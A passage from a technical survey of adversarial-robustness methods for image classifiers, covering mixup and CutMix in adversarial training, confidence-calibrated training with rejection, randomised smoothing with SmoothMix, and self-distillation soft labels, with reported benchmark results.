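Adversarially Optimized Mixup attacks both images together. PGD perturbs each image within its own budget to raise the loss on their mixture, and adjusts the mixing weight at the same time. On a ResNet-18, Bunk and colleagues compared this joint attack with the simpler options of attacking after mixing, which Rice and colleagues had tried, and attacking before mixing, which is the adversarial half of Interpolated Adversarial Training.

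| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training without mixing | 83.3 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 47.3 |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5 | 52.1 | 51.9 | 47.1 |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5 | 49.9 | 49.7 | 46.6 |
| Joint attack on both images | 79.8 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 48.7 |

The AutoAttack column comes from a setting with fewer steps, but the full version gave nearly the same result for the joint attack, 48.6%. Compared with training without mixing, the joint attack raised accuracy by 4.2 points under PGD-100 but only 1.4 under AutoAttack, and it lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Mixing and then attacking raised accuracy by about two points under PGD but did not raise it under AutoAttack. PGD therefore overestimated the benefit of mixing, though by far less than it did for AVmixup or Feature Scattering.

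On the larger WideResNet-34, the joint attack raised accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point and lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 85.1%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 24.9% to 29.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 56.7% to 52.0%. Bunk and colleagues do not give AutoAttack results for CIFAR-100, where the proportional gain under PGD was largest.

### Mixup against CutMix

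CutMix also combines two images, but it pastes a rectangle from one into the other instead of blending every pixel, and it weights their labels by the area each image fills. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) compared CutMix with mixup in adversarial training. They trained WideResNet-28-10 models with TRADES and tested them against a strong combination of the MultiTargeted attack and Auto-PGD with two losses.

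Rice and colleagues had found no gain from mixup over early stopping, and at first Rebuffi and colleagues got a similar result. Mixup prevented robust overfitting, but its best robust accuracy was lower than with ordinary random crops. Mixup overtook random crops when Rebuffi and colleagues added weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses it for testing. With averaging, random crops gave 54.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, mixup about 55.4% and CutMix 57.5%.

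Weight averaging works best when the network keeps changing without getting worse. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions of a CutMix network saved at different points in one training run. All three had about the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images, each made around 888 errors that neither of the others made. Averaging the weights acts roughly like a vote among such versions and can remove some of these errors. With random crops, robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, so including them in the average helps less.

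Mixup did best with $a = 0.2$, which leaves most mixtures close to one of the original images, and robust accuracy fell as $a$ increased. CutMix did best with large patches. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys fine detail needed for robustness, while pasting preserves it within each patch. In support of this, they found that other changes to pixel values, such as inverting the colours, also reduced robustness.

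Soft labels are not necessary for this kind of gain. Cutout, which blanks out part of an image and keeps its one-hot label, also clearly improved on random crops when combined with weight averaging. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of CutMix's labels from that of its images, so the labels may contribute something. However, mixup also uses soft labels and gained only 0.9 points.

CutMix also raised robust accuracy on other networks and datasets, from 57.2% to 60.1% on a much larger WideResNet, from 28.8% to 30.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 21.8% to 23.8% on Tiny ImageNet. On SVHN the gain was only half a percentage point, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute to the extra digits that many of the images already contain.

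Generated images helped more than mixed ones. An earlier version of the work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), found that mixup, Cutout and CutMix all produce images close to the training set. Adding images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 raised the larger network's robust accuracy to 63.6%, and combining them with the image augmentations raised it to 64.2%.

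## Training for low confidence on adversarial examples

The defences described so far train a network to classify altered images correctly. Two other methods train it to have low confidence on altered images. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) lets the network reject images on which its confidence is low. SmoothMix lowers confidence in wrong classes near a training image, which enlarges the region where a proof rules out errors. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) has a similar name but adjusts the perturbation instead of the confidence. It trains a second network to scale down the change to each pixel so that the image keeps its true class.

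### How CCAT sets its labels

Ordinary adversarial training rewards confident answers right up to the edge of the perturbation budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suspected that a network can't sensibly extend this confidence to regions it never trained on, so attackers find errors just outside the budget or with other kinds of change. Uncertainty is a reasonable response to any unfamiliar image, so they trained for that instead:

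1. Leave half of each batch clean, with one-hot targets, so that the network still learns the classes.
2. For each remaining image, search within the budget for the alteration $\delta$ that gives any wrong class the highest probability.
3. Label the altered image with a blend of the one-hot target and the uniform label:
$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$
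4. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on both halves.

The exponent $\rho$ was 10 in the main experiments, which makes the label soften very quickly. With ten classes, it gives these values:

| Largest pixel change, as a share of the budget | $\lambda$ | True-class mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean image) | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
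| 100% | 0 | 0.10 |

On CIFAR-10 the perturbation budget was 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, so a tenth of it was less than one colour level. Every image had the same budget, whereas some methods give each image its own budget and soften its label accordingly.

AVmixup's labels also soften with distance, but they still give the correct class the most weight on ordinary adversarial examples. CCAT uses a uniform label at the full budget and relies on rejection for protection. At test time, the network rejects any image whose highest class probability is below a threshold $\tau$. Stutz and colleagues set $\tau$ to reject at most 1% of the clean images the network would have classified correctly, which gave a threshold of about 0.6 on SVHN.

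They also prove that softer labels can avoid a conflict in ordinary adversarial training. Suppose the data consist of two points from different classes, exactly one perturbation budget apart. Ordinary adversarial training gives each point both labels, so the best classifier under that loss predicts the more common class everywhere. In CCAT, a point moved by the full budget gets a uniform label, so only the clean labels favour one class over the other, and the classifier gets both points right. The example explains why CCAT might preserve clean accuracy, but it is less informative about robustness, because an attacker can still turn either point into the other.

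### Measuring robustness when a network can refuse

Stutz and colleagues measure CCAT by a thresholded robust error. With $c(x)$ for the network's confidence and $f(x)$ for its predicted class, it is

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_n \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,\;c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau} \mathbf{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n]}{\sum_n \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau]}$$

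The numerator counts the images that an attacker can perturb so that the network accepts and misclassifies them. The denominator counts the images with at least one accepted version within the budget. At $\tau = 0$ the network accepts everything, so the formula gives the ordinary robust error.

With a higher threshold, the result isn't comparable to ordinary robust accuracy, which measures how often a network classifies altered images correctly. A network that classifies every clean image correctly and rejects every altered one has zero thresholded robust error, even though it never classifies an altered image.

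Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that a robust network with a reject option can be turned into an ordinary classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large. Such a network is robust at a budget of $\varepsilon$ if it classifies the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within $\varepsilon$. The new classifier takes an image altered by up to $\varepsilon/2$ and uses the network's answer if the network accepts it. Otherwise, it searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one until it finds one the network accepts, and uses that answer. The search always succeeds because the clean image, which the network accepts, is in range. Any image it finds lies within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image, where every accepted answer is correct.

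The search would take far too long to run, but it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. A result with rejection at 8/255 is therefore about as hard to achieve as ordinary robust accuracy at 4/255. By this standard, the results reported for 12 of 14 published detection defences implied classifiers far better than any known, and other researchers had already broken several of these defences. The conversion is only approximate for CCAT because Tramèr counts rejecting a clean image as a failure and Stutz and colleagues do not.

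### Results in the original tests

Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with many restarts, most of them rewritten to raise the confidence of a wrong class, and kept the worst result for each image. They compared CCAT with adversarial training on the same mix of half clean and half adversarial images, and let both networks reject low-confidence inputs. The table gives thresholded robust error, so lower is better. On MNIST the training budget was 0.3 and the larger budget was 0.4. On the other datasets they were 0.03 and 0.06.

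| Thresholded robust error (%) | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Larger budget | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Limit on Euclidean length | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Limit on the sum of all changes | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
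| Limit on the number of pixels | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Changes to the border only | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

Against the attack used in training, CCAT was better on SVHN and somewhat worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A larger network trained with TRADES had an error of only 43.5% on CIFAR-10. CCAT's main advantage was against attacks not used to train either network, except the attack with the larger budget on CIFAR-10.

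It also had a lower error than adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 images, at 10.1% compared with 16.6% before any rejection. On CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and similar damage, its error after rejection was 8.5%, compared with 16.2% for adversarial training and 12.3% for an ordinary network.

On SVHN, the best single attack run gave CCAT an error of 23.6%, but all 84 runs together gave 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues concluded that CCAT is harder to attack, but its larger gap also means that each run missed many errors, so further runs might have found more. CCAT's labels make the network's confidence almost flat near the edge of the budget, so an attack that starts there has little slope to follow. The best single run started from the clean image, where the confidence changes quickly.

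### Attacks that look for confident errors

If a network rejects low-confidence inputs, an attacker has to raise the probability of one wrong class above the rejection threshold. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.05 and leaves the other nine classes at about 0.106 each. The network misclassifies the image, but a threshold of 0.6 rejects it. PGD on the cross-entropy loss can easily end at such a point, because maximising that loss only requires lowering the correct class's probability. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) had already tested a confidence-based defence by using 1,000 PGD steps to maximise confidence in a wrong class.

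Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, trained CCAT networks by the original recipe and attacked them with a new method. The attack targets each wrong class in turn, takes 200 steps to raise that class's probability, and repeats the search with three step sizes and several starting points. They used Tramèr's definition of success, which requires the network to classify the clean image correctly and either reject or correctly classify every altered version. The rejection threshold excluded about 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets.

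| Robust accuracy with rejection (%) | CCAT, attack by Stutz and colleagues | CCAT, attack by Chen and colleagues | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 91.6 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3 | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1 | 45.3 | 46.1 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3 | 9.1 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7 | 27.7 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2 | 8.8 | 10.5 |

The figures for adversarial training come from combining the new attack with AutoAttack. In that comparison, CCAT's accuracy on SVHN at 16/255 was 5.5% instead of 9.1%.

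CCAT kept its advantage at larger perturbation budgets only on MNIST. On SVHN at 16/255, it seemed robust mostly because the first attack missed errors, even though that attack took 1,000 steps from each of ten starting points. Using separate targets and larger steps mattered more than searching for longer, as it had against Adversarial Interpolation Training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CCAT did worse than the same architecture with adversarial training and no reject option, which reached 47.6%.

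A second evaluation gave a similar result on CIFAR-10. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy on accepted images, using a threshold that kept 95% of the correctly classified ones. At 8/255 under PGD-100, CCAT had 51.7% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for TRADES with the same kind of threshold. An attack that aims at several wrong classes reduced CCAT to 34.2% but TRADES only to 53.7%. CCAT beat TRADES at 16/255, by 45.1% to 37.6%, but only under PGD-100, and the attack by Chen and colleagues suggests that this advantage would not hold under stronger attacks.

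Pang and colleagues identify a mismatch between CCAT's training and its rejection rule that may explain the failures. The training labels control the probability of the true class, but the true class is unknown at test time, so the network rejects images based on its highest class probability instead. These two probabilities are equal when the network's answer is correct but can differ greatly when it is wrong. They added a small network that estimates the probability of the true class and rejected images based on that estimate, which raised CCAT's accuracy under the multi-target attack by about two points, to 36.5%.

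CCAT's benefit on damaged images held up better. In the same evaluation, it was more accurate than TRADES on all ten kinds of damage reported, for example 76.3% to 63.5% on images with added fog. Neither evaluation repeated the attacks on a few pixels or on the border, so the evidence for CCAT's large advantages against those attacks still comes from the original tests.

Rejection can help even without soft labels. Chen and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and rejected any image on which a small PGD attack of about 1.4/255 changed the network's prediction. Under attacks designed to defeat both the classifier and this check, robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 was 56.7%, about twice CCAT's.

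### The cost of refusing

Rejecting an altered image may be harmful, for example in a self-driving car that has to read a speed limit, but the measures above treat it as harmless. An attacker who only wants the network to reject images has a much easier task, and CCAT makes it easier still. For 99.3% of MNIST test images, Chen and colleagues found a change of at most 0.02 that made CCAT reject the image, although CCAT had been trained on changes of up to 0.3.

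They then counted a rejection as a failure if the change was no more than 5% of the budget. CCAT's failure rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 72.3% to 100%, while the rate for adversarial training with rejection went from 50.0% to 50.1%. At a budget of 8/255, 5% is less than half a colour level. CCAT is likely to reject images with such small changes because its training labels give the true class a probability of only 0.64 at 5% of the budget and 0.41 at 10%.

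Other rejection defences account for rejected inputs in training or in reporting. *ATRO* (2020) adds a penalty for each rejection to the training loss, but in tests by Pang and colleagues its accuracy under PGD-100 was only 36.0%. *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (2024) reports the share of rejected images beside robust accuracy. Subtracting that share from robust accuracy gives the share of images that the network classified correctly under attack, which is more useful to anyone who needs an answer.

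### Randomised smoothing

The robust accuracies above all depend on which attacks someone ran. Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee that does not. It builds a smoothed classifier from an ordinary one by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and returning the class that the ordinary classifier predicts most often. If this class wins a share $p$ of the votes, no change with a Euclidean length below

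$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a vote share of 90% certifies a radius of 0.64, and a share of 99% certifies 1.16.

The guarantee works because moving an image by a distance $r$ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes can't change. In the worst case, the winning class's share of the votes falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $r$ reaches $R$. The guarantee covers every direction, including those that no attack has tried. It doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result.

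Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. It uses a lower bound that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, which limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$ even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. If the vote among the copies is too close, the classifier abstains, and *SmoothMix* counts the image as a failure. *Robust Privacy* (2026) points out that hiding such abstentions would overstate the guarantee.

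A smoothed classifier's confidence in a class is that class's share of the votes, so rescaling the logits can't change it. Higher confidence in the correct class means greater certified robustness.

### How SmoothMix trains

Jeong and colleagues noticed that smoothed classifiers were often more confident about adversarial images than about clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the correct class won an average of 66.4% of the votes on clean images. After an attack had moved the images by a distance of up to 5, the leading wrong class won 82.0%. A wrong class with that much confidence has a large certified region of its own, which leaves less room for the region around the clean image. SmoothMix tries to shrink it:

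1. Starting from a clean image $x$, take several gradient steps that raise the smoothed classifier's loss, with no perturbation budget. Call the result $\tilde{x}$.
2. Draw $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and ½, and mix the two images as $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda\tilde{x}$.
3. Mix the labels with the same weights, using the smoothed classifier's own prediction for $x$ and a uniform label for $\tilde{x}$.
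4. Add noise to the mixture and train on it, alongside noisy clean images with one-hot targets.

If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 on the clean image, the label halfway to $\tilde{x}$ assigns that class 0.40. Like AVmixup, SmoothMix trains along the direction of an attack, but it goes only halfway because some adversarial copies still look like the original class, and a nearly uniform label would be wrong for them. An optional variant replaces the clean image with its version after the first gradient step and keeps the true label.

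### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label won't change under any perturbation up to that size. At radius 0, it is practically the same as clean accuracy. The table compares CIFAR-10 results for SmoothMix, training on noisy images alone, and SmoothAdv, which adversarially trains the smoothed classifier with one-hot targets.

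| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%), by radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ = 0.25, noise only | 76.6 | 61.2 | 42.2 | 25.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma$ = 0.25, SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma$ = 0.25, SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.9 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma$ = 0.5, noise only | 65.7 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
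| $\sigma$ = 0.5, SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 12.9 |
| $\sigma$ = 0.5, SmoothMix | 65.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 41.2 | 34.5 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| $\sigma$ = 0.5, SmoothMix with one-step variant | 61.8 | 55.9 | 49.5 | 43.3 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 19.8 |

SmoothMix is much better than noise alone at every radius above zero. Its advantage over SmoothAdv is smaller and depends on the radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the basic version of SmoothMix is slightly worse than SmoothAdv at radii up to 0.75 and better from 1.0 onwards.

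The last column can be roughly compared with the usual budget of 8/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a certificate at 1.75 covers every attack within that budget. The best network in the table has such a certificate for 19.8% of test images, which is a lower bound on its robustness. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, but that figure is an upper estimate.

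On MNIST, SmoothMix again helped most at large radii. With $\sigma = 1$ and a heavy weight on the mixed images, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2.5 from 10.9% with noise alone to 28.9%. It also lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 79.8% to 77.9% and clean accuracy from 96.3% to 93.7%. With $\sigma = 0.25$, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 from 93.3% to 96.7% with no loss of clean accuracy.

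The noise causes most of the loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, noise alone gives a clean accuracy of 76.6% for $\sigma = 0.25$ and 65.7% for $\sigma = 0.5$, and with $\sigma = 1$ most methods stay below 50%. SmoothMix lowers clean accuracy by at most another four points, and at $\sigma = 0.25$ its basic version slightly improves it.

Certification shows that these gains are real, which a PGD score can't do, but they may not all come from the soft labels. SmoothMix also trains on images much further from the originals than SmoothAdv does. When Jeong and colleagues limited that distance, certified accuracy on MNIST fell, though it stayed above the result for noise alone. Their main ablations vary the distance, the number of steps, the number of noise samples and the weight of the mixing loss, but none keeps the mixed images and changes only their labels.

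## Soft labels taken from the model's own predictions

SmoothMix takes part of each training label from the classifier's own prediction, as do several methods for ordinary adversarial training. The label for a picture of a truck can then give some probability to car and almost none to frog, whereas label smoothing would give both the same share. These methods usually add between one and four points of robust accuracy, much less than was first reported for Feature Scattering or AVmixup, but their gains hold under the full AutoAttack. They also reduce robust overfitting, and the original argument for them was based on an explanation of why it happens.

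### One-hot targets as label noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training introduces wrong labels into the training set. The attack changes the image, but training keeps the original label. If the change makes a cat look slightly more like a dog, the right label might be 90% cat and 10% dog. If the true labels of many such images were drawn from that distribution, about a tenth of their one-hot cat labels would be wrong. A large network can memorise wrong labels, which lowers its training loss but makes it worse on new images.

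To measure the mismatch, they use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two label distributions (0.1 in the cat example). The share of wrong labels $p_e$ is at least the average of this distance over the training set, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the set grows. For a one-step attack on an ideal classifier, they derive

$$p_e \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M$$

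Here $q$ is the average probability that the ideal classifier assigns to the true class on clean images, $L$ limits how fast its output can change, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of that output near the image. For small budgets, the bound grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the clean images. This would explain why robust overfitting weakens when the budget is small or the images are unambiguous.

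The bound is uninformative, though, if every clean image has only one plausible class, because $q$ is then 1 and the right-hand side is negative. A person hardly notices a change of 8/255 and would label most attacked photographs as before. The argument is more convincing if the "right" label means the best prediction from the patterns a network uses, because an attack does change those patterns.

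Dong and colleagues also prove that an adversarially trained network's predictions are close to the correct label distribution if the training images are close together. With ten classes and 95% confidence, the guarantee is vacuous unless the training set has at least 18 images for every neighbourhood about the size of the perturbation budget. Photographs are rarely that similar, so the evidence for using these predictions as labels has to come from experiments.

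### Overfitting on a fixed set of adversarial images

In adversarial training, the images keep changing because the attack depends on the current weights. To avoid this complication in their key experiment, Dong and colleagues altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images only once, using PGD-10 on a robust network, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on these images with standard training for 1,000 epochs. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the network clearly overfitted, while a network trained on the unaltered images did not. Gaussian noise of 80/255, which they chose to produce about the same test error as the adversarial images, did not cause overfitting either.

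So overfitting doesn't require an attack that keeps changing, and damage to the images isn't enough to cause it. The experiment is weaker evidence that the labels are wrong, because adversarial changes, unlike Gaussian noise, contain patterns that networks associate with other classes. A network that learns to connect those patterns with the original labels could do worse on new images even if a person would agree with every label. Whether that counts as label noise depends partly on the definition.

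Other results fit this account. In adversarial training on 5,000 images, robust overfitting shrank as the perturbation budget was reduced. It also shrank when Dong and colleagues kept only the images that a group of robust networks classified most confidently. When they trained a fairly large network for more than 1,000 passes, its robust test error eventually fell again, as often happens in ordinary training with many wrong labels. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Soften to Defend* that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights stays about the same size until the learning rate drops and then grows, as it does when an ordinary network memorises wrong labels.

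### Labels from an earlier robust network

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to train twice. They first train a network $f$ by ordinary adversarial training, and then train a second one on the labels

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda f(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image and $T$ divides the logits of $f$. They choose the $T$ and $\lambda$ that make the labels fit held-out adversarial images best. On those images, predictions from an overfitted network stand in for the one-hot part, because the true label would fit itself perfectly. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at the best point in training and at the end.

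| Robust accuracy (%), best / last | One-hot targets | $T$ = 2, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | Fitted $T$ and $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4 / 41.4 | 48.8 / 46.3 | 49.1 / 48.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8 / 19.8 | 25.8 / 23.6 | 26.4 / 26.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.2 / 15.4 | 17.9 / 17.2 | 18.3 / 18.4 |

The fitted labels nearly eliminate robust overfitting, but a developer who already stops training early gains less than two points. With TRADES, the gain on CIFAR-10 was only about a quarter of a point. TRADES already has a soft target built in, because it trains the output on an attacked image to match the network's output on the clean one.

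### Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, avoid the first round of training. Their method, ADR, takes its labels from a running average of the network's own weights:

1. After each update, move the averaged weights slightly towards the current ones, $\theta_{avg} \leftarrow 0.995\,\theta_{avg} + 0.005\,\theta$. The network with these averaged weights is the teacher.
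2. Run the teacher on the clean image, divide its logits by a temperature $\tau$, and apply the softmax to get probabilities $P$.
3. Decide how much weight the teacher's prediction gets for this image. If the teacher is wrong, reduce the usual weight $\lambda$ by the gap between its favourite class and the true class:
$$\lambda_x = \max\big(0,\ \lambda - (\max_k P_k - P_y)\big)$$
4. Form the label $\tilde{y} = \lambda_x P + (1-\lambda_x)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)$.
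5. Use PGD-10 to find an altered image $x'$ that raises the loss $-\sum_k \tilde{y}_k \log p_k(x')$, where $p$ is the output of the current network, and update the weights to lower the same loss.

Both the attack and the training loss use the soft label. Wu and colleagues use one label for the clean image and all its altered versions because they found that a robust network's output changes little under attack.

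Step 3 ensures that the correct class has the highest probability in the label. Suppose the teacher gives a cat image 0.3 for cat and 0.7 for dog, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. Without the adjustment, the label would be 0.37 cat and 0.63 dog, and the network would learn to predict "dog". The gap between the teacher's two probabilities is 0.4, so the teacher's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the label becomes 0.65 cat and 0.35 dog. In general, if the gap is $g$ and the weight stays above zero, the true class leads the teacher's top class by $(1-\lambda)(1+g)+g^2$, which is positive when $\lambda$ is below 1.

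On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training and $\tau$ falls from 2.5 to 2, both along a cosine curve. The teacher has learned little early in training, so the high temperature keeps its predictions close to uniform and the one-hot target gets more weight than it does later. On CIFAR-100, $\tau$ falls from 1.5 to 1. On Tiny ImageNet, $\tau$ falls from 2 to 1.5 and $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

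These labels can become much softer than they look because they feed back into the teacher. A temperature above 1 softens the teacher's predictions, the network learns the softer labels, and the next predictions are softer still, until the one-hot part of the label stops further softening. Suppose a ten-class network fits its labels exactly, has equal logits for all the wrong classes, and gives the same output for clean and attacked images. The probability of the true class then settles at about 0.44 with the starting settings for CIFAR-10 and about 0.18 with the final ones. In this simple case, the schedule makes labels softer over time even though the temperature falls. Labels in actual training are probably less soft, since networks are usually more confident on the clean images given to the teacher.

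### What ADR gains

On a ResNet-18, ADR raised the best AutoAttack accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 points and left clean accuracy about the same or higher.

| Accuracy (%) | One-hot, robust best / last | ADR, robust best / last | One-hot, clean | ADR, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8 / 43.2 | 50.4 / 47.2 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.0 / 19.7 | 26.9 / 24.2 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 18.1 / 15.9 | 19.5 / 18.8 | 45.9 | 48.2 |

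About half of the robust overfitting remained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gain is unlikely to be luck. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, ADR averaged 54.9% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 52.6% for one-hot targets, and the worst ADR run (54.7%) beat the best one-hot run (52.8%). With TRADES, ADR gained 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 1.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on Tiny ImageNet. It needs one extra forward pass per batch, which adds about 2% to the training time of a ResNet-18.

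The teacher is also a usable classifier, and averaging weights improves robustness without any change to the labels, as Rebuffi and colleagues found with CutMix. Wu and colleagues report each combination, and the results for a WideResNet-34-10 are less flattering to the labels:

| AutoAttack accuracy (%) | One-hot | ADR | One-hot, averaged weights | ADR, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.1 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
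| CIFAR-100 | 28.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 30.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20.8 | 21.9 | 22.8 | 23.0 |

Averaged weights with one-hot targets beat ADR on all three datasets. Adding ADR's labels to weight averaging gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points, but on the smaller ResNet-18 it gained about one point. Wu and colleagues did not retune $\lambda$ and $\tau$ for the larger network, which may have weakened ADR's results there.

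Their main results also use adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains a network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as to its input. With AWP and averaged weights, ADR reached 28.5% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues compare this figure with four other methods that use a teacher, which scored between 25.7% and 26.7%. ADR alone scored 26.9%, about the same as the best of them.

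In the ablations, a small $\lambda$ and a temperature of about 3 gave the best clean accuracy, while robust accuracy required a larger $\lambda$. Changing both during training improved robustness over keeping them fixed. Starting from an already robust network raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 83.7% but didn't raise robust accuracy further.

### Two teachers and averaged weights

Tianlong Chen and colleagues proposed distillation with weight averaging in *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening* (2021). They train a new network on labels from two previously trained networks, one trained adversarially and one not, and average the new network's weights starting at the first drop in the learning rate. In tests by Dong and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the method raised the best robust accuracy from 47.4% to 50.0%, and accuracy was still 49.9% at the end of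 training. Training with labels from the robust teacher alone, with the same $T$ and $\lambda$, had given 48.8%, so the second teacher and the averaging account for nearly half of the gain.

The results depend on the settings. On SVHN, the best robust accuracy rose only from 47.8% to 47.9% until Dong and colleagues tuned $T$ and $\lambda$, which raised it to 50.6%. On CIFAR-10, changing when the averaging started and how fast it ran lowered the best robust accuracy to 49.0% and the final accuracy to 48.0%.

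### Low Temperature Distillation

*LTD* (Chen and Lee, 2021) uses only an ordinary teacher that has had no adversarial training. The teacher's softened predictions replace the one-hot targets for clean images in TRADES. The method keeps the student's temperature at 1 throughout, which avoids the inflated logits of defensive distillation.

Their two-class calculation shows why slight softening is easier to justify than heavy softening. Lowering the true class's probability from 0.999 to 0.99 brings the label closer to the correct distribution whenever the other class's correct probability is above about 0.004. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 does so only if the other class's correct probability is above about 0.22, which is rare in a dataset of clear photographs.

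With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, Low Temperature Distillation raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.1% to 55.1% with TRADES and from 56.2% to 56.9% with AWP. On CIFAR-100 with AWP, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 28.9% to 31.1% and clean accuracy from 60.4% to 64.3%. The largest gain was on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, from 38.1% to 42.1% on a wide ResNet-50. The baselines are published RobustBench results, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gains.

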